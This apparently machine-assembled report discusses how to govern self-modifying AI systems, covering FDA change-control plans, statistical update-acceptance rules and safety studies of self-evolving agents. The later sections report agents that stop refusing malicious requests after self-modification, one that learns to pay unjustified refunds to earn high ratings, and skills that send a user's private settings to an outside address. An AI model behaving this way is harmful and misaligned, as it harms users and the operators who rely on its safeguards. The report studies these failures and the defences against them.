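*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a search of FDA databases by Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues. Of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, which the researchers call a possible missed opportunity. Makers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, so the process seemed generally accessible, and the researchers concluded that unidentified barriers were holding others back.

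The team also looked at which parts of each plan had been reported. A list of modifications was available for 90% of plans, a protocol for 83%, a scheme for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were available for 72%, so at least one was unavailable for about a dozen plans. The FDA recommends that makers describe their plans in public documents so that users can follow what may change, but users of those dozen devices could do so only in part. Among the plans with a notification scheme, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions for use, and only 33% put a notice in the device's interface, where a nurse would be more likely to see it during a shift.

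The figures in Eglovitch's account are evidence that the FDA will authorise a range of changes in advance. They do not show how often it has let software make those changes alone, because they do not separate plans that allow automatic updates from plans in which a person releases each version. The record is also short for judging safety, and a count of authorisations does not show how many planned changes makers installed or how those versions performed on patients.

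### When small changes add up

A plan might allow a long series of changes that are individually harmless but harmful in combination. How much harm can build up depends on what the maker compares each new version with. Suppose sensitivity starts at 92%, the permitted loss is one percentage point, and each monthly update reduces sensitivity by 0.8 points. If the maker compares each version only with its predecessor, every update passes, and after a year sensitivity has fallen by 9.6 points to 82.4%. In general, with this comparison, *n* updates can reduce sensitivity by up to *n* times the permitted loss.

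If the maker also compares each version with the original, the total loss cannot exceed *z*. In this example, the second update would fail because it would bring the total loss to 1.6 points. The FDA asks for both comparisons. This answers the simplest form of the objection, and does so better than a physician who compares each night's draft only with the previous night's.

The FDA applies the same idea to competitors. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a PCCP, the competitor must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, devices across the market could gradually drift through a series of permitted changes. Once the FDA has cleared the modified device in a later submission, however, competitors may use that version for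 comparison, and the agency does not intend to re-review the adequacy of changes that followed the plan.

Comparing a modified system with the original reveals only changes in what the maker measures. Suppose a tenth of patients are under forty, and sensitivity for them falls from 92% to 74% while it rises from 92% to 94% for everyone else. Overall sensitivity stays at 92% (0.1 × 74 + 0.9 × 94). The FDA asks makers which high-risk subgroups they will evaluate and how they will notice changes within them, so a good plan would catch this, provided someone had thought to include patients under forty.

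Interactions between changes are harder to assess. Three optional changes produce 2³, or 8, possible versions of the device, and a maker can test them all, but twenty produce more than a million. This is a good reason for the FDA to want short lists, and it makes the impact assessment better suited to a device with a few planned improvements than to an agent that adds a rule to itself every night. A plan could limit the number of changes allowed before a person examines the whole system again, to guard against the decline that *Self-Healing Harness* found as rules accumulated. The FDA asks makers how often they expect to update a device, but it sets no such limit.

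Test data also become less reliable with repeated use. If a maker tests version after version on the same cases, some will pass by luck or because developers have learned what the cases contain. This risk is small when a system is updated once a year but large when it is updated daily. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent it.

### Systems with open-ended outputs

The monitor either raises an alarm or does not, so its maker can count its mistakes, but a system built on a language model may receive any question and give a different answer each time. In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asks how regulation should deal with this. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

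Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options for controlling changes, from the maker only documenting a change in its quality system to the FDA authorising it beforehand. The agency names PCCPs as one possible mechanism for certain changes the maker can anticipate.

The paper's central proposal is to evaluate these devices somewhat as medicine evaluates doctors, who are not tested on every patient they might meet. The maker would first benchmark the finished device on up to ten elements, such as whether it recognises emergencies, stays within its role and performs equally well for different groups. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for instance by running the device in shadow mode on live cases. After a change, the maker could repeat the benchmarks.

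This offers a way to write a plan for a system whose changes nobody can list. The plan would describe what the system must still be able to do and leave the edits open. But if any new instruction is acceptable as long as the assistant passes the benchmark, the description of modifications rules out very little, and the regulator is mainly approving the tests. Advance approval is then close to automated acceptance, except that a regulator has examined the tests and can act against a maker that departs from them.

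The most contested question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch measures one version, frozen months earlier, on one population, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics also says openly that this approach would save makers money, and it sells the services they would need. Its argument is good for devices that keep changing, because evidence about the launch version becomes less relevant with each update. It is weaker where the first failure may kill someone, because monitoring detects a failure only after it has happened.

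Lenz (2026) is more sceptical in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Makers should derive their pass marks from the device's design requirements, but Lenz points out that the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a product with varied outputs. Lenz suggests that this question should come before any discussion of how to assess the risks. Lenz also notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed later data to fill some gaps in the evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice.

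Lenz's first point is the more serious one for advance approval, because under a plan without a defensible pass mark, the developer commits only to running tests. According to Innolitics, the FDA has suggested comparing the device's answers with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with what a median clinician would do. This partial solution could work for triage, where clinicians routinely assign levels of urgency, but it will work less well for long conversations, where two good doctors might say quite different things.

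The FDA had received more than 500 comments on the paper, which offered conflicting advice, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the agency's plan to grade risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It warns that grading risk too strictly or too loosely could delay useful tools or discourage investment, and asks for a framework that hospitals can operate.

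Makers can also limit how much of a product is open-ended. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a language model that handles the conversation around a fixed protocol. A plan for such a product could allow the wording to vary but not the protocol.

### Changes that come from a supplier

A PCCP binds the maker of the device, but many generative devices run on a model that another company owns and updates, and the maker cannot promise what that company will do. Approval of the model is not enough either, because the FDA wants the maker to evaluate the finished device. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how makers should detect and respond to a supplier's changes. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible ways to do this.

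The supplier could agree by contract to keep a named version available and give notice before retiring it. The maker could then list "move to the supplier's next version" as a planned change, run the full set of tests on the new model and switch only if it passes. Both versions would have to be available during testing. Facchini found that notice periods vary widely, so a plan with eight weeks of testing would work with some suppliers and be impossible with others.

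The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information, including commitments to notify customers of updates. Makers could refer to the file in their own submissions. The agency concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Kayla Cristales, an attorney at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up relying heavily on companies to provide updates.

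Technical controls do not depend on the supplier's goodwill. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether a maker could rerun a fixed performance test every night to catch an unannounced change of model. Such a test costs little and would probably reveal a large shift. But it detects the change only after the device has used the new model on patients, and it can miss a shift in cases that the test does not include. Lenz also notes that the FDA's quality rules call for renewed verification when a maker changes the design, but a generative device may drift without any distinct change to trigger it. A nightly or weekly test would at least run whether or not anyone had declared a change.

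### A plan for the triage assistant

The FDA might not regulate the triage assistant. Under its policy on decision support, that depends partly on whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. If the FDA did not regulate the assistant, the hospital, as its owner, could still adopt the same kind of plan.

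The description of modifications might let the nightly program reword the assistant's questions, change their order and add new ones, but forbid any instruction that lowers the urgency assigned to a group of patients by age, symptom or vital signs. Monday's draft with extra questions could then go live once it passed the tests. The plan would not cover the other draft, with its rule about patients under forty, however well it scored. If the assistant is a regulated device, a significant change of that sort would probably need a new submission, and the emergency physician's signature would not replace it.

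Added questions can do harm, because they take time and the answers may change the assistant's recommendation. The protocol therefore still has to test them, and the hospital should judge them by what later happened to the patients, not by nurses' ratings. It should count both urgent cases the assistant missed and patients it wrongly marked as urgent, as the FDA's paper suggests for tools of this kind, because an assistant that marks everyone as urgent also does harm. It should also report results for patients under forty separately and compare each version with the one the hospital first approved.

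The plan would specify the model version, schedule repeat tests, and require the last approved instructions to be restored if the results crossed a set limit. The day shift would see a short on-screen notice describing what had changed overnight.

The nightly schedule is the part of the plan least likely to work. Suppose the department sees five patients a day who are under forty with chest discomfort and normal vital signs, and one in 200 of them has a serious heart condition. With one such case every forty days, a test on the previous day's patients would almost never include one, and even a month's patients would include none nearly half the time. Ten years of records would hold about ninety, enough for a rough comparison. But if the program tested a new draft on those same ninety cases every night, its drafts would soon be fitted to them, and the results would no longer show how well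 a draft would work on new patients. A hospital that took the plan seriously would probably let the assistant change its instructions only a few times a year.

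## The case for letting automated tests decide

Under automated acceptance, people write the tests and set the pass marks, and software applies them to every change. In its pure form, it allows any change that passes. Advance approval also relies on tests, but it limits the kinds of change a system may make.

The main attraction of automated tests is coverage. People would need 667 hours to review the 8,000 notes that forty note-saving assistants produce in a day, but software could test them all. It would test the last note as thoroughly as the first and apply the same pass mark even when a deadline was close. Anyone who doubted a decision could rerun the test. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a fixed rule of this kind for applications built on language models. The rule uses five measurements to decide whether to promote a new version, hold it or roll it back.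 In a case study, it detected severe regressions early without slowing releases.

Tests are also fast. *ANNEAL* (Hakim, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repairs its own operating procedures. In the paper's example of a failed hotel booking, the agent finds the faulty step, drafts a repair, tests it and installs it in under two minutes. If a change turns out badly, software that monitors the results can restore the old version within minutes, whereas a committee that meets weekly would leave the fault live for three and a half days on average. A hospital that has a doctor approve every change can also use software to reverse one, so the dispute is about whether tests are good enough to approve changes.

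The obvious test, accepting any change that scores higher than the current version, works badly. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, applied this test to agents that revised their own reasoning instructions, memory and workflow over 30 rounds. On separate questions, almost half of the accepted updates were no better than the versions they replaced. Defenders of automated acceptance therefore propose stricter procedures.

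### One procedure, step by step

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* describes a procedure called Evidence-Governed Evolution (EGE). The owner first names at least one goal that changes should advance and sets a minimum worthwhile gain, δ, for each. The owner also names the abilities to protect and sets a maximum tolerable loss, ε, for each. For the triage assistant, the goal might be fewer needless urgent flags, and recognising heart attacks might be a protected ability.

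When the system proposes a change, EGE freezes the change so that the version tested is the same one that may go live. A controller outside the system then draws cases that were not used to write the change. The old and new versions handle the same cases, so an unusually hard batch affects both.

An automatic evaluator, often another language model, scores the results, and it may be too generous to the new version. EGE therefore checks the evaluator on a second fresh sample against a more trusted method, such as human judges who do not know which version they are scoring. It combines the two samples into a cautious estimate of the real gain:

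L = measured gain − allowance for sampling error − upper estimate of the evaluator's bias

The change passes if L ≥ δ for at least one goal and L ≥ −ε for every protected ability. Statisticians call the second condition a non-inferiority test. It requires evidence that any loss is smaller than ε. This is a stricter standard than finding no loss, because tests on small samples often miss real losses. EGE measures gains against the current version and losses against a fixed reference version.

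Some requirements must be met regardless of the score. For example, a change that gives an agent access to forbidden data fails however well it performs. A change that passes every check then goes to a canary release, in which the changed agent handles a small share of the traffic under stopping rules the owner set beforehand. The agent may not modify itself during this trial, and the change becomes permanent only if the results stay within the limits.

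The paper tested the statistical part in simulations, without a real agent. Each condition had 3,000 campaigns of ten candidate changes, about half of them harmful. The harmful changes lowered performance by 0.10. In one condition, the evaluator overrated every candidate by 0.25, so the harmful changes looked like gains of 0.15. In that condition, a rule that skipped the check on the evaluator accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns, while EGE accepted none. When the evaluator's error was 0.10 or zero, neither rule accepted a harmful change.

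EGE's caution also led it to reject good changes. With 5,000 cases in each sample, it accepted only 53% to 76% of them, and it needed 20,000 to accept them all. When the second sample was unrepresentative and understated the evaluator's bias, EGE accepted a harmful change in every campaign.

### Measuring losses against a fixed version

EGE uses a fixed reference to keep small losses from adding up, and the FDA asks makers to compare new versions with the original device for the same reason. If each update were compared only with the one before it and allowed to lose 0.5 points, 30 updates could lose 15 points in total. Comparing each with a fixed version would limit the total loss to 0.5 points.

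A series of approved updates can gradually make a product worse, a problem drug researchers call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. A hypothetical maker of a diagnostic test kept proposing versions that lost a little sensitivity (the share of ill patients the test correctly detects) and gained half as much specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears), or the reverse, in alternation. When software compared each proposal with the latest approved version, it approved about nine updates, and both measures fell from about 0.79 to 0.72. When it compared proposals with the first version, both stayed near 0.78.

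But comparing every update with the original version protects only the original level of performance. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Software that compared them only with the first version approved about 42 updates. Some were clearly worse than versions already in use, but were approved because they still beat the original. Final sensitivity was 0.75, compared with 0.80 when the latest version was the reference. Feng and colleagues solved this by requiring each proposal to be acceptable against every version approved so far.

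Under EGE, the owner can replace the reference only if the new one passes a test against the old one. Each of these tests has its own tolerance, so the system can lose at most the current tolerance plus the tolerances of all the replacements. If each tolerance is 0.5 points and the owner replaces the reference twice during 30 updates, the system can lose at most 1.5 points.

These limits hold only if the test cases keep resembling the cases the system meets in use. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier guarantees against bio-creep require the data to come from the same distribution throughout. A self-modifying system can itself break this requirement. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, notes that a deployed edit changes the conditions in which it is judged. Sengupta's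 design corrects for this, but the paper does not prove that the combined design is safe.

### Passing by luck

Suppose a system proposes 100 worthless changes, and the test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each one. About five will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A system that proposes one change a night would take just over three months to propose 100, and one that generates proposals quickly could do it in an afternoon.

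The usual remedy is an error budget. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5% across 100 tests, the owner can allow each test an error rate of 0.05%. If the number of tests is unknown, the allowance can shrink with each test. EGE makes the *j*-th test's share proportional to 1/*j*², so the total stays finite however many tests are run. Later changes therefore need stronger evidence. In the paper's example of planning to recognise a change that beats its threshold by 0.10, the first change needs 84,564 cases for each measure and the hundredth needs 231,929.

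Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, compared automated tests on a small numerical task where they knew the true effect of every change. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals. A quick check on eight cases accepted at least one change that brought no improvement in 76.5% of the sequences. When they added a confirmation test with an error budget, they saw no such mistakes, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about 8.9 times as much testing. A confirmation test without a lifetime budget did just as well, so the benefit came from testing twice. On the same task with a stricter standard of accuracy, the quick check made no mistakes, and confirmation only added more testing.

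Gao, Qi and Cui compared several rules on real language-model agents, using two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. The table averages their results over six combinations of benchmark and model. The last column gives the largest fall from an earlier peak.

| Rule for accepting an update | Accepted updates that were no better | Final gain (points) | Largest fall (points) |
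|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 45.6% | 23.6 | 5.0 |
| Statistical test of each update separately | 1.1% | 22.4 | 0.01 |
| TRUST, which limits the share of bad updates among those accepted | 2.8% | 24.8 | 0.05 |
| Limit on the chance of any bad update, looser test | 0% | 2.8 | 0 |
| Limit on the chance of any bad update, stricter test | None accepted | 0 | 0 |

The two strictest rules prevented errors mainly by rejecting almost every update. One accepted three updates in 900 rounds, and the other accepted none. The rule that accepted any update that raised the score ended almost level with TRUST, the method that Gao, Qi and Cui propose, because later improvements made up for the bad updates. A temporary fall of five points hardly matters for an agent that answers trivia questions, but in triage it would affect every patient who arrived before the agent recovered.

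TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its experimental results. With the settings in these experiments, the guarantee allows up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lose ten points or more. TRUST also compares each update with the current version, so small losses could in principle add up.

### LinkedIn's support agent

LinkedIn uses many of these ideas in a production customer support system. In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe a program that typically revises the agent's instructions once a week, and also when help articles change or monitoring detects a decline. It scores a set of candidate prompts, keeps the best, combines pairs of them, makes small changes and repeats. Business rules are fixed, and a prompt that breaks one is discarded or scores zero.

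The program may change the prompts and how the agent searches for help articles. The underlying model and the snapshot of help content stay the same during each round. LinkedIn keeps versions of the prompts, search settings, evaluators and content. The agent keeps no hidden memory between conversations, and lasting knowledge has to go through the same evaluation and versioning. After regression checks on stored cases, a new version gradually receives more traffic. If it fails the guardrails, the system can return to the previous version. Wang and colleagues don't mention anyone signing off each version.

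In a two-week trial, LinkedIn randomly assigned half its users to the new system and half to the old agent, which had a handwritten prompt, a fixed search method and periodic human quality checks.

| Measure | Old agent | Self-evolving system |
|---|---|---|
| Product and technical questions resolved without a human | 33.7% | 42.7% |
| Cancellations completed without a human | 61.9% | 66.6% |
| Conversations sent to the right human team | 38.2% | 68.8% |

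Customer satisfaction, user ratings, response times and moderation incidents did not get worse. This is good evidence that the whole system beat the one it replaced. It is weaker evidence for self-modification, because the new system also let the agent decide when to search, and the trial did not separate the effects of the two changes. Two weeks would include about two weekly updates, too few to show gradual drift.

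The offline tests have weaknesses too. Over two rounds of prompt evolution, the best prompt's accuracy at deciding where to send a conversation rose from 66.7% to 73.3%. But the test set had only 30 cases, so the gain was from 20 correct answers to 22, and the program had picked the best of several prompts on those same cases. The automatic evaluator agreed with human labels on 87% of a sample of support chats. Agreement fell to 67% when Wang and colleagues reduced the evaluator to a single overall score, which supports testing each important quality separately, as EGE does.

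### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' computers and receives new detection rules over the internet. Engineers write the rules, so the software does not modify itself, but in 2024 a rule that passed automated checks could go out to every customer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how a faulty rule passed those checks and reached customers.

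In February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. The mismatch stayed hidden because every test, including the fixed set of 12 automated cases, used a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never looked for the missing value. The first four rules of this type also used the wildcard and worked normally.

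On July 19 CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one of them used the last field. A program called the Content Validator had passed both rules because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. On customers' machines, the software tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. According to The Hacker News (2024), a trade publication, the update crippled millions of devices.

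According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the rules at 04:09 UTC and reversed the update at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The reversal protected machines that came online afterwards but came too late for those that had already crashed. Ten days after the update, the number of Windows machines running the software was back to about 99% of its earlier level. The company had released the rules because of the tests in March, its "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the success of the earlier rules.

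The validator was a poor second check because it was built on the same mistaken assumption it needed to catch. Running the new rule on a few real machines would probably have exposed the fault within minutes. A staged release would have done this automatically, but CrowdStrike did not yet use one for these rules.

Defenders of automated acceptance can point out that manual testing had missed the fault too, and that CrowdStrike responded mostly with better automation. It now tests every new rule, checks that the number of values matches, and releases rules in stages with a waiting period after each. Customers can choose when and where they receive updates, but none of the listed fixes requires a CrowdStrike employee to approve each rule. This is a reasonable defence of automated checks in general. However, the incident also shows that a record of successful releases proves little if none of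 them exercised the faulty part.

### What nobody thought to measure

The main objection to automated acceptance is that tests measure only what someone thought to measure. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* concedes that no finite set of measures can guarantee abilities it leaves out. For example, a test suite that scored only task success would not detect the safety losses that Shao and colleagues found in self-modifying agents.

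Better scoring can reveal some failures that an average hides. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) proposes counting the individual cases that change from pass to fail. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 cases, and an update fixes eight failures but breaks five cases that had passed. The score rises to 83, so a rule based on averages accepts the update. Zhang's method treats the five new failures as a serious warning, and someone can look up which cases they were. However, it only counts cases already in the test set.

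Defenders reply that human reviewers also look only for problems they can think of, and that people can preserve what they learn by adding it to a test suite. After the July failure, CrowdStrike required tests of every field for all future types of rule, so engineers do not have to remember the incident. Staged release can also reveal problems that nobody predicted, if they affect something the owner monitors. Fixed limits on an agent's permissions prevent many kinds of harm without anyone having to foresee the change that would cause them.

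This reply is convincing when failures are frequent, visible and minor. If a support agent gives a bad answer, the customer asks for a person, and LinkedIn can add the case to its tests. When failures are rare and serious, the first one may hurt someone before anyone writes a test for it. A careful reviewer may also recognise a danger that no test covers, as the emergency physician could with the rule about patients under forty.

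Tests also become less useful if the system can fit its changes to them, and useless if it can edit them. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the evaluator, the confirmation data and the record of the error budget in a layer that the system cannot change.

A test procedure also needs evidence that it rejects bad changes. Hakim and colleagues built one with a scoring stage, two vetoes and up to eight trial runs in an isolated environment. In their 27 main runs, it accepted every repair the agent proposed, and none needed a rollback. The repairs worked, but these runs provide little evidence of what would happen to a harmful one. More usefully, Hakim and colleagues found in a separate test that the system escalated all six changes affecting authorisation before installing them, so even this largely automated design does not let the tests alone decide on the most sensitive changes.

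### The triage assistant under automated acceptance

Under automated acceptance, the hospital's nightly program would send its chosen draft to a separate set of tests that it could not alter.

Monday's draft about patients under forty would do well on the goal of fewer needless urgent flags. Whether it passed would depend on the protected abilities. If the hospital tested only overall agreement with its nurses, the draft would pass, since it affects about five of the 200 patients a day and the nurses would agree with it in nearly every case. If the tests also included the around ninety patients in ten years of records who fitted the rule and had a serious heart condition, the draft would fail, because it tells the assistant not to mark any of them as urgent. The software would reject it at two in the morning, and would do so as reliably on the sixtieth night as on the first.

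A subtler draft would be much harder to judge. Suppose the assistant correctly flags 81 of those ninety patients, and a rewording reduces this to 77. The difference could easily be chance. The ninety cases also become less informative each time the program uses them, and new cases arrive too slowly. At 200 patients a day, the department would need about 423 days to collect the 84,564 cases that EGE's planning example requires for one measure of the first change. More efficient tests need fewer cases, but none could judge a nightly change on new heart patients when one arrives only every forty days.

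A canary release would not help with this danger either. If the new version handled 5% of patients, it would get one of these heart patients about once every 800 days. The trial would still be worth running, because it would quickly reveal a crash or a flood of urgent flags.

For this assistant, a failed test is therefore much more informative than a pass. The hospital could safely let software reject any draft, including drafts about urgency. It could also let software accept changes that pass the tests and a short canary release, provided their faults would show within days, as with a clearer wording of a question. A draft that changes who counts as urgent could pass every test the hospital can run and still be dangerous, so it should go to a physician after it passes.

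## Whether unreviewed self-modification makes systems less safe

Human approval of self-modifications would matter little if systems usually stayed as safe afterwards as they were before. Researchers have tested this mainly by measuring an agent's safety before and after it modifies itself. Some count how often the agent refuses harmful requests, such as a request for a computer virus. Others count how often it does harm during ordinary work, which is the bigger worry for a hospital because nurses rarely make harmful requests to a triage assistant.

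In September 2025, Shao and colleagues published the broadest set of experiments. They coined the word "misevolution" for self-modification that leads to unintended and harmful results, and looked for it in agents that changed their own memory, workflow, tools or weights.

### Losses on every route

To test memory, they used SE-Agent, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious programs. The agent refused 99.4% of them without the strategies and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights were the same in both tests, and the strategies came from ordinary programming work.

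In the workflow test, AFlow started with a single step in which a model wrote an answer. It spent 20 rounds searching for an arrangement that scored better on normal programming problems, and in the winning one the model wrote three answers and a final step combined them. A person reviewing this workflow would have seen nothing alarming in it, but refusals of the malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final step tended to select the more detailed answer. In one case it selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server over a version that only printed a message.

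The tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an archive and could write a tool to do it. It then received a second archive, which might contain a file path designed to reach outside the intended folder. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. About half of these failures involved flawed tools, and the rest involved sound tools that the agent used without the necessary checks. This is weaker evidence about self-modification than the memory result, because 65.5% is a failure rate, not an increase in failures. An agent that wrote fresh code for each task might have made many of the same mistakes.

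Agents were even worse at vetting other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in 371 copies of popular GitHub projects and asked agents to turn the copies into tools. The highest refusal rate among the six models was 7.3%.

In one study, self-training reduced safety in every model tested. The researchers retrained two small models with the Absolute-Zero method for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, and self-generated training data could reduce it even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that its rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

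### How one refund changed an agent

An agent can also become unsafe suddenly as its memory accumulates. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that stored its conversations along with the customers' feedback. They ran it for 100 rounds and tested it with ten queries after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable for the first 50 rounds. Then a customer unreasonably demanded a refund, the agent paid, and the customer gave it a high rating. By round 60 the agent had learned the rule that refunds earn high ratings, and its safety had collapsed.

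The feedback *r* in the update rule accurately reflected the customer's pleasure, but it left out the company's interest in refusing unjustified claims. One record could do so much damage probably because the agent relied on only a few similar past cases. The error could then grow, because each further refund was likely to earn another good rating and add another record.

An audit at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. With self-training, someone watching the trend could have stepped in early, but there was no such trend here. However, the experiment followed one agent with ten test queries, so it illustrates the mechanism, but an owner cannot use it to predict how many rounds will pass before a collapse.

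A larger test suggests that many models share the weakness. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback. In one medical case, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Seven leading models gave no unsafe responses without these histories, but an average of 71.8% of their responses were unsafe with them. GPT-5 had the lowest rate. The researchers designed the histories to elicit unsafe responses, so the figure measures susceptibility, not how often such histories arise in practice.

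Of all these experiments, this one is closest to the triage assistant, which also learns from quick ratings.

### Harmless experience can still reduce caution

The fall in refusals after ordinary programming work is harder to explain, because nobody rewarded the agent for anything harmful. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigates how this happens. The researchers let agents built on seven models collect experience only from harmless tasks, on websites and in simulated households, and then gave them harmful tasks.

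All seven became more likely to carry out the harmful tasks. To check whether longer prompts caused the increase, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful browser tasks that agents carried out.

| Model | No experience | With harmless experience | With filler of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
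| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

The filler made little difference, so the content of the experience was responsible. Zhao and colleagues read through cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that the memories mostly described how to get a task done. They contained steps such as opening a container and placing something in it, but little about when to stop. Retrieving more memories at once made agents less safe, although each memory was harmless. Safety did not recover with time and continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps.

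These losses are much smaller than the 45-point fall in SE-Agent's refusals, but they are stronger evidence of a general effect because they appeared in every model and the filler test rules out an obvious alternative explanation.

An agent that obeys harmful requests more readily may still behave well when given innocent ones. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, using agents that save procedures as reusable skills. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local settings files to a team address, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, another user asks only for the standard scripts. The agent follows the saved skill and sends that user's private settings to an outside address.

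Researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on sequences that mixed malicious tasks with harmless ones. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 later did harm in a new session that contained only innocent requests. No agent using one of the methods, SkillOpt, did harm in the new session, according to the main automated judge. Averaged over the combinations, agents did harm in 13.1% of the innocent tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks in the earlier sequences with harmless ones, the rate fell to 1.5%.

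Harmless experience therefore seems to make agents more obedient, but not often harmful to people who make ordinary requests. It does not guarantee safety. In a separate test of two combinations, Mao and colleagues found harm in 16% of innocent tasks before any malicious exposure, and the refund agent went wrong because of a rating. Still, an organisation that lets strangers use a self-modifying agent takes a larger risk than one that limits it to trusted staff.

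### What happened when researchers tried to fix it

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat their memories as "for reference only" and to decide independently. In the workflow's final step, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety.

| What the agent changed | Measure | Before self-modification | After | After, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
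| Memory, coding agent | Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory, cases with past feedback | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The instructions restored roughly a quarter of the lost refusals in both cases. For outside tools, an instruction to assess the project's safety first worked much better, raising Qwen3-235B's refusals of malicious projects from 7.3% to 69.0%. Extra safety training after self-training lifted one model's safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. The researchers also recommended scanning new tools for flaws and checking them again on reuse, but tested neither.

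Another idea is to let the agent remember its refusals as well as its successes. Zhao and colleagues found that this largely stopped the rise in unsafe behaviour, but it also made the agents refuse too often, so they completed fewer harmless tasks. A triage assistant with the same problem might send every difficult case back to the nurse.

Inspecting each change was more effective. Mao and colleagues built a system called SafeEvolve, in which one model reads every new skill and marks the unsafe parts, and another can delete or narrow those parts but cannot add anything. SafeEvolve also records when a skill leads to harm later, and eventually retires that skill. For two learning methods on one agent, the share of tasks with harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share completed also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a gentler version, which first checks that a repaired skill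 still works, the agent completed 52.0% of tasks, and harm occurred in 5.3%.

Both stages of SafeEvolve contributed. Without the retirement rule, agents retrieved unsafe skills twice as often in the new session. A check at adoption, the focus of all three views of approval, therefore misses some problems that appear only in use.

### Newer models

Later studies still find these weaknesses, even though models have improved a great deal since 2025. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful memories, found that unsafe responses dropped substantially when researchers removed the memory, and that the problem also occurred in a more realistic memory system.

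*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested three more recent models: Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each ran a personal assistant with access to a fictional person's email, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant did ordinary tasks and could revise its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then prevented further changes and compared the assistant on new tasks with a copy that had never modified itself.

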